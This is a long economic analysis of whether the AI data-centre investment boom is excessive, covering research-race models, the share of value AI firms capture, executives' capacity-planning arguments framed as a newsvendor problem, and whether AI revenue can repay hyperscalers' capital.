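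Charles Jones and John Williams combine the opposing forces in one model of economic growth in *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2000). Firms copy one another's projects and destroy one another's profits, which encourages too much research, but they also create knowledge and customer benefits that they can't charge for. With realistic numbers, the model economy usually did too little research. It did too much only when firms duplicated a lot of work and the interest rate was also high.

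These findings seriously weaken the argument that a race must be wasteful because firms take business from each other. Bloom and colleagues counted that effect and found that spillovers still outweighed it. But they measured research at normal levels of spending. When several companies multiply their budgets within a few years, other people may well learn less from the last dollar spent than they did from the average dollar.

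### Do chips and buildings resemble research?

Many people can use a discovery at the same time, but computing capacity used for one customer isn't available to another. It is therefore plausible that social returns far exceed private returns for research, but less so for data centers. Customers may still get more value than they pay for, but rivals don't learn much from another company running its servers.

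However, much AI research uses those same machines. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), which examines how AI appears in the US national accounts, describes data centres as crucial to AI production. AI laboratories need chips to test ideas and train models as well as to serve customers, so some hyperscaler capital spending is also research spending.

AI spending could be worthwhile for society even if only a small share of it goes to research. Suppose that research computing brings society $3 for each $1 it earns its owner, and that all other computing brings only 80 cents, because the rest of the revenue comes at rivals' expense. Firms build until the last dollar they spend earns back only a dollar. Society also gets back at least a dollar if 9% or more of that last dollar goes to research. If research computing brings society only $1.50, the required share rises to 29%.

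There are good reasons to use the lower figure. Several laboratories may be running similar experiments and keeping the results secret, in which case each pays for knowledge that already exists elsewhere. Still, the secrets don't seem to last long. The OECD counts the developers whose models offer the best combinations of quality and price, and finds that their number has risen from two to eight in three years. A developer typically stays in that group for only a few months. Large spillovers would produce this pattern, although some of the newcomers may have reached the same methods independently, with expensive computing of their own.

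Chip suppliers are another group of outsiders who gain. If Nvidia sells a chip for much more than it costs to make, the difference goes to Nvidia's shareholders and uses up no resources. A company that buys a chip it doesn't need may lose the full price, while society loses only the cost of making it.

That argument is weaker when chip factories are full. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* cites projections that AI chips will take 60% of the output of Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's advanced N3 production lines in 2026 and 90% in 2027, up from 9% in 2025. TSMC can't expand those lines quickly. For now, when it makes an unneeded AI chip, society may lose whatever another customer would have made with the same capacity, which could be worth as much as the chip's price.

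### How much of the value do firms keep?

The growing-prize example can take customers into account with one more number. Let k be the share of AI's total value that the firms receive as revenue, after running costs but before the cost of capital. If revenue is 2√X, total value is 2√X/k. For society, an extra unit of spending adds 1/(k√X), and it is worth making as long as that is more than 1. The best level of spending is therefore

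X = (1/k)².

The four firms care only about their own revenue, so they still spend 1.75², or 3.06. That is too much only if 1.75 is greater than 1/k, which means k must be above about 57%.

| Share of value that firms receive (k) | Best spending for society | Race spending, as a multiple of the best | Potential net benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 3.06 | 56% |
| 80% | 1.56 | 1.96 | 16% |
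| 70% | 2.04 | 1.50 | 5% |
| 57% | 3.06 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 50% | 4.00 | 0.77 | 2% |
| 25% | 16.00 | 0.19 | 32% |

A share of 70% happens to give the same ratio as the BIS baseline. Spending is then 50% too high, but society loses only about 5% of what it could have gained, because the first dollars spent above the best level return almost as much as they cost. Large overinvestment can therefore cause fairly little waste, though the waste is greater if productivity disappoints.

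Even then, society loses less than the firms do. Suppose k is 50% and the race is expected to produce a total value of 7, half of which would go to the firms. If AI turns out to be half as productive, the firms lose 1.31, as before, but the total value is still 3.5, more than the 3.06 that everyone together gave up to get it.

The 57% threshold depends on the number of firms and the elasticity of demand. It is 67% with two firms and approaches 50% as the number of firms grows. In the three cases from the earlier table, it is 84% with the most elastic demand, 57% in the middle case, and 25% with the least elastic.

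In an ordinary market, where every customer pays the same price, firms would fall slightly short of all three thresholds. The demand curves behind those cases imply that firms would receive 80%, 50% and 20% of the value. In each case, firms would together spend about three-quarters of what would be best for society. This is the standard result that a few competing sellers produce too little because they keep the price above the cost of producing one more unit.

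The fact that firms take revenue from each other doesn't by itself show that the AI race goes too far. Spending could be excessive if laboratories are paying several times over for the same discovery, as in Loury's model, or if sellers can charge each customer nearly as much as that customer would pay. It could also be excessive if firms misjudge demand or harm people outside the transaction.

### What is the share likely to be?

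The 2.2% that Nordhaus found measures profit above normal costs as a share of the net gain, whereas k measures receipts before paying for capital, so the 2.2% can't simply be used as k. Suppose a data centre costs 100, including a normal return for investors, and produces benefits of 200, of which its owner receives 105. The owner keeps 5% of the net gain, but k is 105/200, or 52.5%. So k can be close to the threshold even when profits are tiny.

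The studies by Bloom and colleagues are easier to translate because they compare what an extra dollar brings society with what it brings the firm. When four firms race, a ratio of 1 corresponds to a k of 57%, a ratio of 2 to 29%, and a ratio of 4 to 14%. In the example, society would want four times as much spending as the race produces at a ratio of 2, and sixteen times as much at a ratio of 4. Applying those multiples to data centres would be risky, but they show how much depends on whether computing really resembles research.

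Direct evidence on customers' gains is mixed. The BIS annual report notes that studies of individual tasks often find time savings of 20–50%, while estimates for the whole economy put the gain in productivity growth below 1% a year. If a $30 monthly subscription saves five hours a month for a worker whose time costs $60 an hour, the saved time is worth $300 and the seller receives a tenth of that value. The seller's share is much higher if the worker spends most of the saved time checking the model's answers.

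The investment figures also don't show how much everyone else benefits. Wachter and Wachter calculate that, if the companies are investing sensibly, the build-out implies between 5 and 58 percentage points of additional cumulative GDP growth by 2030. Even then, a trillion dollars of revenue could be most of the total benefit or a small fraction of it.

Competition on price is the main reason to expect AI laboratories to capture a low share of the value they create. Suppose a law firm would pay up to $100 to have a model review a contract. A laboratory with no competitors could charge $90. If the firm can instead run an open-weight model for $15, the laboratory can charge only $15 plus whatever its better quality is worth to the firm. The review is still worth $100 to the firm, but the laboratory's share of that value has fallen from 90% to perhaps 20 or 30%.

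Silicon Continent argues that AI models don't lock customers in, and that laboratories will struggle to profit from what their models learn in industries such as machine tools, where users control their own data. Lock-in is much stronger at the chip bottleneck further up the supply chain. This suggests that model developers will keep a smaller share of the value than chip makers do.

A lower share also gives firms less reason to race. If competition halves prices without changing what AI is worth to customers, the four firms' revenue halves at every level of spending. In the example, they then cut their spending by three-quarters, and the risk becomes that they build too little.

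Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) points out that cheap competitors such as the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek could reduce the reward for innovation by shortening the time a leader enjoys its profits, but could also push firms to race harder to avoid being driven out of the market. Firms that expect only a few survivors may also accept low prices now in the hope of charging more later. Their spending depends on the share they expect over the whole life of the investment, and today's prices may be a poor guide to that share.

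### Costs that fall on outsiders

Data centres can also harm people who neither own nor use them, most visibly through their demand for electricity. Data centres accounted for 22% of Irish electricity demand in 2024, and contracts already signed could raise that to 31% by 2034, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The BIS annual report says AI's demand for computing is already putting pressure on electricity prices.

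Part of a higher electricity bill is a transfer from households to power companies rather than a loss to society. Pollution is a loss, unless the data centre's owner pays for the damage. More competition between AI developers does not necessarily increase pollution. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two developers that choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. In the model, a dominant developer that collects most of the profits has a stronger incentive to keep expanding on carbon-intensive power. In a market of intermediate size, competition can lead at least one developer to run entirely on renewable energy.

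Unsafe AI could cause much larger losses. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that the advantage of being first can lead rivals to release AI systems too early, especially when their technologies are similar. Competition can also delay releases, because a firm may wait for its rivals to find out whether a system is safe. Companies can avoid some of the risk by spending on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a model provider's spending on safety benefits every company that builds on the model, so its value grows with the number of those companies.

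In the growing-prize example, harm to outsiders lowers the share at which the race becomes excessive. If each dollar of spending does 20 cents of damage, society's cost is $1.20 and the threshold falls from 57% to 48%. Suppliers' profits raise the threshold. If 20 cents of each dollar is profit for a chip maker with spare capacity, society's cost is 80 cents and the threshold is 71%.

Twenty cents of damage per dollar spent is only an illustration. On spending of $730 billion a year, it comes to $146 billion, the same as the expected cost of a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster costing $146 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year. If the build-out raised that chance to one in a hundred, the damage would be $2 per dollar spent, and the race would be excessive unless firms received less than about 19% of the value they created.

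## Why do executives say that building too little is the bigger risk?

Executives usually argue, rather than citing benefits for outsiders, that a company with too little compute stands to lose more than one with too much. They can be right, and a firm that acts on this argument will often have idle machines without having made a mistake. But some of the business they fear losing would go to a rival, and that loss is no reason for the industry as a whole to build more.

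### What the executives have said

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, made the best-known version of this argument on an earnings call in July 2024. Ross Sandler of Barclays suggested that AI had been "underbuilt" in 2023 but might be "overbuilt" in 2025, according to Sherwood News. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Even if Google overinvested, he said, it would still have the infrastructure. Alphabet spent $13.2 billion on capex in the quarter he was discussing, according to Fierce Network.

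Alphabet now spends almost four times as much per quarter, and its managers sound no more cautious. In July 2026 they told analysts they were increasingly optimistic about the return on their capital, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). In October Pichai said AI investments were increasing the number of Google searches, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

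Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but he thought building too slowly was the greater risk if superintelligence (AI smarter than people) turned out to be possible (Fortune, 2025). At the end of that year, Meta agreed to "write this check" for $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the new models, he told the podcast Cheeky Pint in *Muse Wonder* (2026). His chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, recalled that it was "not clear at all that it was going to work" (NDTV, *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work*). Susan Li, the finance chief, repeatedly took Wang aside to warn him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms" (Witman, *A 44-minute call and a memo*, 2026).

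Andy Jassy of Amazon bases his case more on contracts. In his April 2026 shareholder letter, he wrote that Amazon was "not going to be conservative", but that it was not spending about $200 billion "on a hunch" either. He said customers had already committed to a substantial portion of what its cloud business, AWS, would build that year, with OpenAI alone committing more than $100 billion. He made a similar argument in October, when he said customers were taking up capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it.

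Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the most detailed account and is also the most worried about buying too much. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so a laboratory has to order compute for 2027 before it knows how much its customers will want. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, but if growth slowed to fivefold a year, it would reach only $250 billion.

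Amodei said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute a year in expectation of the faster growth, but its revenue reached only $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save it from bankruptcy. He therefore bought less and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away. He suspected that some competitors had "not written down the spreadsheet".

### How much should a firm build before it knows demand?

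The calculation can be short. Operations researchers call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

Let Cu be the firm's loss for each machine that it needs but does not have, and Co its loss for each machine that stands idle. The firm builds q machines, and F(q) is the chance that demand turns out to be no higher than q. One more machine saves Cu if demand exceeds q and costs Co if it does not. It is worth adding as long as

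Cu · (1 − F(q)) > Co · F(q).

The firm stops when the two sides are equal, which gives

F(q) = Cu/(Cu + Co).

If each machine a firm is short costs it $3 and each idle machine costs it $1, the firm should build enough to cover demand in 3/(3+1), or 75%, of outcomes. If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 150 machines, that means building 125.

Average demand is 100, so the firm is building a quarter more than it expects to need. It has idle machines in 75% of outcomes, and the average across all outcomes is about 28. Building 100 would cut that average to 12.5 but raise the average shortage from about 3 to 12.5. The firm's total expected loss would rise from $37.50 to $50.

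When an idle machine earns nothing, Cu/(Cu + Co) is the profit margin on a machine in use. In Amodei's example on the podcast, a laboratory pays $50 billion for compute that brings in $150 billion from customers. Each dollar of compute it fails to buy loses $2 of profit, and each dollar of compute that sits idle loses $1. On those numbers, a laboratory should buy enough compute to meet demand in two-thirds of outcomes. Amodei also said that a profitable year mostly means the laboratory underestimated demand when it ordered, and a loss means it overestimated. If so, a single year's loss is weak evidence of whether the order was sensible.

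The calculation supports Pichai only below 125 machines, where building too little is the greater risk. At 125 the two risks are equal, and beyond that building too much is the greater risk. An executive who calls underinvestment the bigger danger at $13 billion a quarter, and is just as confident at $51 billion, must believe that likely demand has grown about as fast as the budget. It may have (Google Cloud's revenue doubled in the past year), but showing that requires evidence about demand, which the comparison of risks doesn't provide.

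### What an idle machine costs

Surplus compute costs less if it has another use, and Amodei's laboratory gives its surplus to its researchers. If that recovers half the cost, Co falls to 50 cents and the best capacity rises to about 136. Amodei was careful not to overstate this benefit, because each extra dollar of research computing adds less than the one before.

In October 2025 Zuckerberg said that Meta would use any spare compute for its advertising and apps, but by July 2026 the company was planning to sell it to other companies. Hoffman describes this change in *Meta money grab is a plea to investors* (2026) and thought it could suggest that Meta had nothing better to do with its chips, though she allowed that a company might stockpile compute with resale in mind. But resale works badly when demand is weak everywhere, because every owner then has machines to rent out at once. Co is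 therefore likely to be highest when the firm has the most idle machines.

The waste also depends on what is idle. According to Jassy's letter, data centre buildings last at least 30 years, while chips and servers last five or six. An idle year therefore wastes about 3% of a building's life but 17–20% of a chip's. *AI Capex Arms Race* notes that Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. So the case for building generously is much stronger for buildings and power connections than for chips, which account for most of Alphabet's infrastructure spending.

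Idle machines cost a company much more if they bankrupt it. Suppose that a laboratory fails if more than 40 machines stand idle, and that its owners then lose a business worth $200. Once it has 90 machines, each additional one raises the chance of failure by one percentage point, which adds an expected cost of $2. Before counting that risk, the 91st machine has roughly a 60% chance of saving $3 and a 40% chance of costing $1, for an expected gain of about $1.40. Because this is less than $2, the laboratory should stop at 90, even though a richer company facing the same demand would build 125. Amodei and Pichai can therefore disagree about which risk is greater and both be right about their own companies.

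### The part that comes from rivalry

Suppose that $2 of the firm's $3 loss on each missing machine is profit on business that goes to a rival instead. The firm is still right to count all $3, but the industry as a whole loses only $1, the same as it loses on an idle machine. For the industry, the fraction therefore falls to one-half and the best capacity to 100.

| Whose losses count | Loss per missing machine | Loss per idle machine | Share of outcomes in which capacity covers demand | Best capacity |
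|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | $3 | $1 | 75% | 125 |
| The industry | $1 | $1 | 50% | 100 |
| The industry and its customers | $3 | $1 | 75% | 125 |

The firm builds all 25 extra machines because of rivalry. It would build them even if it knew the odds exactly, and uncertainty alone would not justify them. They raise the industry's expected loss from $25 to $31.25 for each firm that builds this way.

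The last row adds customers' losses. If a customer who cannot get a machine loses $2 on top of what the industry loses, society's loss is back to $3 and the firm's choice of 125 is about right.

The $2 is also a transfer only if a rival has a machine to spare. When every company is short at once, as Amazon and Microsoft say is roughly the case now, some customers go without and the industry loses the sale. The $2 may still be a transfer over a longer period, if customers sign with whoever can supply them first and then stay. Nobody has published the split between lost and diverted sales, which is the most important number missing from this calculation.

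Amodei and his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, disagreed over the same point. Amodei asked whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year would achieve substantially more than buying $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei agreed there was some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. Late in 2025, he had himself said that the danger of buying too little was losing customers to competitors, according to TechYes' *Anthropic ai bubble warning*.

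### Ordering in two steps

The calculation treats the order as a single decision. In practice, a firm can order some machines now and decide about the rest when it knows more.

Suppose the firm will learn in six months whether demand will be above or below 100, and can still add machines in time. It should then order 87.5 machines now and another 50 only if demand will be above 100. This halves its expected loss, from $37.50 to $18.75. Even if building too little is worse than building too much, that alone doesn't determine how much to order today, because a firm that starts with a small order can still expand later.

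Lead times limit how well waiting for news works. Jassy writes in his letter that AWS pays for land, power, chips and other equipment 6–24 months before it can bill customers. A firm that waits six months may then go another year or more without the machines, and a rival may take the site or the customers in the meantime.

Renting can cover part of the gap. Alphabet told analysts in July that it was using other companies' capacity, including SpaceX's, to serve large customers until its own was ready. Renting is expensive, and CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that the finance chief expected it to squeeze margins. But a firm that can rent loses only the extra cost of renting, not the customer. If that loss is $1 per machine instead of $3, the firm's best capacity falls from 125 to 100. Companies presumably still prefer to own partly because there may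 be no capacity available to rent.

Long contracts have the opposite effect because they commit a firm to spending before the news arrives. Alphabet's contracted future spending rose by about $500 billion in the second quarter of 2026, to $811 billion, according to *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026).

### Managers who would have to admit a mistake

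So far Cu and Co have been the company's losses, but the executive who sets the budget may face different ones. In *The gunslinger's dilemma* (2026), Buntz points out that an executive who overspends when everyone else does can say he followed the consensus, whereas one who waits and turns out to be wrong has left the company behind. If the blame for an idle machine matters to the executive only half as much as the loss matters to the company, he chooses as though Co were 50 cents and builds about 136 machines. The laboratory with a use for its surplus builds the same number, but here each idle machine still costs shareholders the full dollar, so the extra 11 are a loss to them.

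The economist Dean Baker is more concerned with how executives respond to bad news. In *What Does AI Say About The Hyperscalers' Decision*, published in Eurasia Review, he imagines executives who come to believe that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot pay for the capacity they have promised to lease. Their companies would do best to stop building, but the executives would then have to admit to wasting hundreds of billions of dollars, which would probably end their careers. Since AI might still pay off, they keep building. If Baker is right, the two-step order loses much of its value, because the executives who receive the bad news have a reason to ignore it.

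Baker put the question to three chatbots, and all of them agreed with him. Their agreement adds little support because his prompt included the claims that the executives expected further investment to fail and feared being fired. He concedes that he may have biased the answers. Career incentives could explain why executives who privately doubt the investment would keep building, but Baker offers no evidence that any of these executives has such doubts.

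His account also understates how much shareholders punish spending. According to The Daily Upside, they disliked Amazon's $200 billion plan when it appeared in February, and the share price had not fully recovered by April. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% in October after a report of weaker profits than expected, negative cash flow and higher capex to come. Meta's rose 9% on the news that it might sell spare compute. But The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race* describes analysts spending much of Alphabet's July call asking Pichai whether Google was falling behind. Chief executives get blamed both for building too much and for building too little, and it is not obvious which they fear more.

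The companies respond that the demand is real. Amazon cites its customers' commitments, though these depend on the customers' ability to pay. Meta cites Muse, the AI agent it launched in September, which more than 10 million people used in its first six weeks. "Our investments are paying off," Zuckerberg said in Meta's results release (2026). As recently as July, according to Dina, he had told staff that the bets had not yet come to fruition. He also said on the podcast that Meta had expected to need several attempts before Muse caught on. Because Muse's early success surprised Meta, it is weak evidence that the odds were good when the company invested.

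### An owner whom nobody can dismiss

Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes, according to a headline that ran beside Quiroz-Gutierrez's *'Country of geniuses in a data center'* (2026). Baker treats him as a partial exception because he acknowledged losing about $80 billion on the metaverse, Meta's virtual-reality project, and kept his job. He could cancel data centres without fear of dismissal, and he has a strong financial reason to do so if he loses confidence in them, since his share of the loss would be about $26 billion if Meta wasted $200 billion.

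Zuckerberg's votes also mean that other shareholders cannot overrule him if he is too optimistic, or if he wants Meta to lead in AI more than they do. Selling voting shares to raise money would normally reduce his share of the votes. In October Meta announced a class of non-voting shares, which it can sell to raise capital or use to pay employees. The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026) reports that, according to Meta, these shares will keep Zuckerberg in charge "into the next era". He will be able to raise money for more data centres without giving the new investors any say in how many Meta builds.

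## Can AI revenue repay the capital?

Meta's outside shareholders cannot stop it from building too much, so they depend on its data centres earning enough to repay them. Economists have a standard way to calculate how much that is. By that measure, the capital already in use at the big cloud companies seems to earn roughly enough, but the capital on order needs sales that do not exist yet.

### What the machines must earn each year

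Multiplying the user cost of capital, introduced in the first section, by the value of the industry's machines gives what they must earn:

required yearly gross profit = (required return + depreciation) × capital stock.

Gross profit here means sales minus running costs such as electricity, repairs and staff, before any deduction for the machines themselves.

Wachter and Wachter supply all three numbers. They use a required return of 15%, which is high because AI is risky, and depreciation of 25%. In their model, the spending of 2024–27 leaves the five hyperscalers with about $1.67 trillion of AI capital. The requirement is therefore

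(15% + 25%) × $1.67 trillion ≈ $670 billion a year.

About $420 billion of that replaces lost value, and $250 billion goes to investors.

The $1.67 trillion is probably too low, because firms in the model expand only at the start and then just replace what wears out. Their actual spending is still rising, so more of the equipment will be new at the end of 2027. Adding up the yearly purchases and depreciating each by 25% a year gives $1.97 trillion. But resale prices of used AI chips fit a depreciation rate nearer 15%, and large, profitable companies may accept a return of 8%. Those assumptions lower the requirement to about $480–500 billion.

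| Capital counted | Value at the end of 2027 | Required return | Depreciation | Required gross profit a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model estimate | $1.67 trillion | 15% | 25% | $670 billion |
| Purchases of 2024–27, added up | $1.97 trillion | 15% | 25% | $790 billion |
| The same purchases, gentler assumptions | $2.15 trillion | 8% | 15% | $490 billion |

None of these amounts is due yet. For purchases up to the end of 2026, the method in the second row gives $1.17 trillion of capital and a requirement of about $470 billion. Some of those machines will not be switched on until 2027.

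### Revenue is not gross profit

If running costs take 30 cents of each dollar of sales, a gross profit of $670 billion requires sales of about $960 billion. Adding the AI laboratories' sales to the cloud companies' would overstate progress towards that sum, because some money would be counted twice, as the first section explains. In its latest quarter Anthropic paid its compute suppliers about $58 for every $100 of revenue, so the companies' accounts together show sales of about $158 for each $100 that customers spent. SpaceX's prospectus lists one such payment, $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic for computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

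How much of a laboratory's revenue counts as profit depends on which costs are subtracted. Anthropic published its accounts this autumn in an S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) examines the accounts for the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion.

| Costs deducted | Left from each dollar of revenue |
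|---|---|
| Compute used to serve customers | 85 cents |
| The same, plus cloud partners' fees and marketing | 66 cents |
| All compute, including research and training, but no fees or marketing | 45 cents |

Anthropic probably could not stop doing research and keep its customers, so the first row is probably the wrong one to use. Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). OnlyCFO therefore tries counting half of research and development as a cost of sales, which leaves about 55 cents, but admits that the choice of half is arbitrary.

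None of these margins directly matters to the owner of the chips, who recovers their cost through rent. Amazon therefore needs Anthropic's compute bill to be large, although Anthropic needs it to be small.

### What the companies are earning now

The figures in the table are third-quarter results multiplied by four, except for OpenAI's, which is the yearly rate The Wall Street Journal reported for the end of November.

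| | $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | 50 |
| Anthropic's revenue | 68 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 39 |
| Revenue of AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud | 439 |
| Operating profit of AWS and Google Cloud | 116 |

The first two rows count sales through cloud partners differently. When a customer buys $1 of AI through a partner, OpenAI records only its own share, about 20 cents, while Anthropic records the whole dollar, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI's customers may therefore be spending well over $50 billion. Even so, the two leading laboratories' sales are far below what the capital will require, and the Journal reported that OpenAI's sales had barely changed in two months.

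Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The company had run short of compute and bought $5 billion worth on short contracts, which cost significantly more than long ones, according to the filing as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but nearly all of that came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, which cost the company more on paper as its value rises. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months, Sacra reports.

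Anthropic is not in trouble today, but it has committed to spend $895 billion, almost all of it on compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, about one and a half times Anthropic's current revenue. Anthropic can cancel roughly $37 billion of that, a contract with SpaceX's AI business, at 90 days' notice from early 2027, but most of the rest is binding. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and that nobody yet knows whether the slower third quarter was a pause or the first sign of a saturated market.

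The cloud companies' results are more encouraging. In the third quarter AWS grew by 39%, Azure by 48% and Google Cloud by 103%. Depreciation has already been deducted from operating profit, so that profit only needs to cover the required return. Based on the Wachters' capex figures, the assets Amazon and Alphabet bought in 2024 and 2025 were worth about $325 billion at the end of 2025, and a 15% return on that is $49 billion a year. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the combined quarterly operating profit of AWS and Google Cloud rose by $14 billion, equivalent to $56 billion a year (Amazon's results; Qian (2026), *Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet Cloud Comparison*).

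So the extra profit is about what investors would want. The comparison is crude. Machines bought in early 2026 had begun to contribute, and not all of the growth came from AI. But Alphabet also uses much of its equipment for search and advertising, and the $56 billion excludes what it earns there.

Amazon's later purchases would have to earn much more. Jassy expects AWS to grow by over 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would raise its sales from $184 billion to about $360 billion a year. Amazon's purchases from 2024 to 2027 would be worth roughly $540 billion at the end of 2027, and at a user cost of 40% they would have to earn almost $220 billion a year. AWS would need to keep 60 cents of each dollar of sales before depreciation. Under the gentler assumptions it would need only 38 cents, and it already keeps 39 cents even after depreciation. Amazon's plan therefore looks reasonable if Jassy's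 forecast is right, though the calculation leaves out Amazon's spending in 2028.

Critics often compare one year's AI revenue with one year's capex, which is too harsh a test because equipment that lasts several years does not have to earn back its price in one. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026), for example, compares the $60–70 billion of yearly AI revenue that Microsoft and Amazon disclose with about $400 billion of capex in 2026. At a user cost of 40%, $400 billion of equipment has to earn $160 billion a year, which is still more than twice the disclosed revenue, even before counting running costs. However, some of the equipment is not yet in service, and some is not for AI.

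### Backlogs and negative cash flow

Signed contracts make Jassy's forecast more believable. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that AWS has a backlog of $578 billion and Google Cloud has one of $561 billion. Qian notes that Google expects to record more than 55% of its backlog as revenue within two years. That averages at least $154 billion a year, a quarter more than Google Cloud's current sales, without any new customers.

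But Anthropic's minimum commitments are $110 billion to Amazon and $114.5 billion to Google, about a fifth of each backlog. OpenAI has also promised AWS more than $100 billion, so the two companies probably account for about a third of AWS's backlog. AWS has found customers for that share, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI and Anthropic can find customers of their own.

Free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) looks worse than sales or profit. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion in the year to September, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter. Microsoft's was positive, at $18.6 billion according to the Business Times. That was about $10 billion more than analysts had expected, partly because late deliveries had held down its capex.

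Negative free cash flow is normal for a company that is expanding fast, even if every investment is good. Suppose that a machine costs $100 and earns $45 a year, after running costs, for four years. A company buys one machine in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, and each starts earning a year after it is bought. In the third year the company receives $135 and spends $400, so its free cash flow is minus $265, even though each machine will return $180 over its life. If each machine earned only $20 a year, free cash flow that year would be minus $340, and each machine would lose $20 over its life. An outsider who saw only the free cash flow could not easily tell whether the machines were a good investment.

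A company with negative cash flow needs savings or outside money to continue. The Business Times reports that hyperscalers sold $194 billion of bonds in the first half of 2026, compared with $17 billion in all of 2024. Interest on those bonds is due on schedule, even if the revenue arrives late.

### How long does a chip earn money?

Depreciation is the largest item in the requirement and probably the least certain. Most of the big companies spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft published by Georgetown University, argues that AI chips last only one to three years. If half of a $100 billion investment goes on computing hardware, annual depreciation is $8.3 billion on a six-year schedule and $16.7 billion on a three-year one. Companies using the six-year schedule would therefore overstate their yearly profit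 by $8.3 billion if the chips last three years. But the paper's examples also include four-year and five-year schedules, and at five years the overstatement falls to $6.7 billion.

The claim that chips physically fail so soon rests on one unnamed Google engineer, who thought a heavily used chip would last one to two years, or three at most. The case that chips become obsolete is stronger, because the paper estimates that producing a token (a fragment of text, the unit AI companies charge for) costs about five times as much on a three-year-old chip as on the newest one.

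The paper also concludes that by 2030 the industry will have a revenue shortfall of more than $1.5 trillion a year, nearly double an earlier estimate by the consultancy Bain. This figure deserves little weight, because the paper appears to confuse return on capital with profit margin. To get $2.3 trillion, the top of its range for required revenue, it appears to divide $350 billion of yearly capital costs by a 15% return on capital, as though 15% were the profit margin on sales. At AWS's margin of 39%, covering $350 billion requires about $900 billion of revenue.

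An old chip can also be worth running long after it has stopped being worth buying. Its owner has already paid for it, so running it loses money only if the rent falls below the running costs. Suppose a chip rents for $10,000 in its first year and costs $2,000 a year to run, and newer chips push its rent down by 30% a year.

| Year | Rent | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| 2 | $7,000 | $5,000 |
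| 3 | $4,900 | $2,900 |
| 4 | $3,430 | $1,430 |
| 5 | $2,400 | $400 |
| 6 | $1,680 | Switched off |

This chip works for five years but earns 73% of its lifetime gross profit in the first two. By then, five-year depreciation has charged only 40% of its cost. So the critics can be right that profits look too high early in a boom, even if the chips last as long as the accounts assume.

Better evidence on rents would settle much of this. In the third quarter, Anthropic found that short contracts cost much more than long ones, which suggests that chips are scarce. But in the example, rent averages about $5,500 over five years, so the rate on a one-year contract would be nearly twice the rate on a five-year one even without a shortage. High resale prices are also ambiguous, because used chips sell well as long as new ones are hard to get.

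### Are the machines busy?

AI hardware in operation seems to be in heavy demand. D'Innocenzio reports that Amazon is installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, and Anthropic says in its filing that customer demand exceeds the available compute. Microsoft and Alphabet both buy capacity from others.

Some chips may still sit idle for lack of electricity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips in storage that it had no way to plug in. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted about $200 billion of projects blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026. Storage is expensive when rents are falling. The chip in the example would lose 45% of the gross profit it would have earned if it spent its first year in a warehouse.

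None of these statements includes a utilisation rate, the share of time that machines spend doing useful work. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it needs the machines, so Amazon could truthfully report that it had sold all its capacity while some of it was idle.

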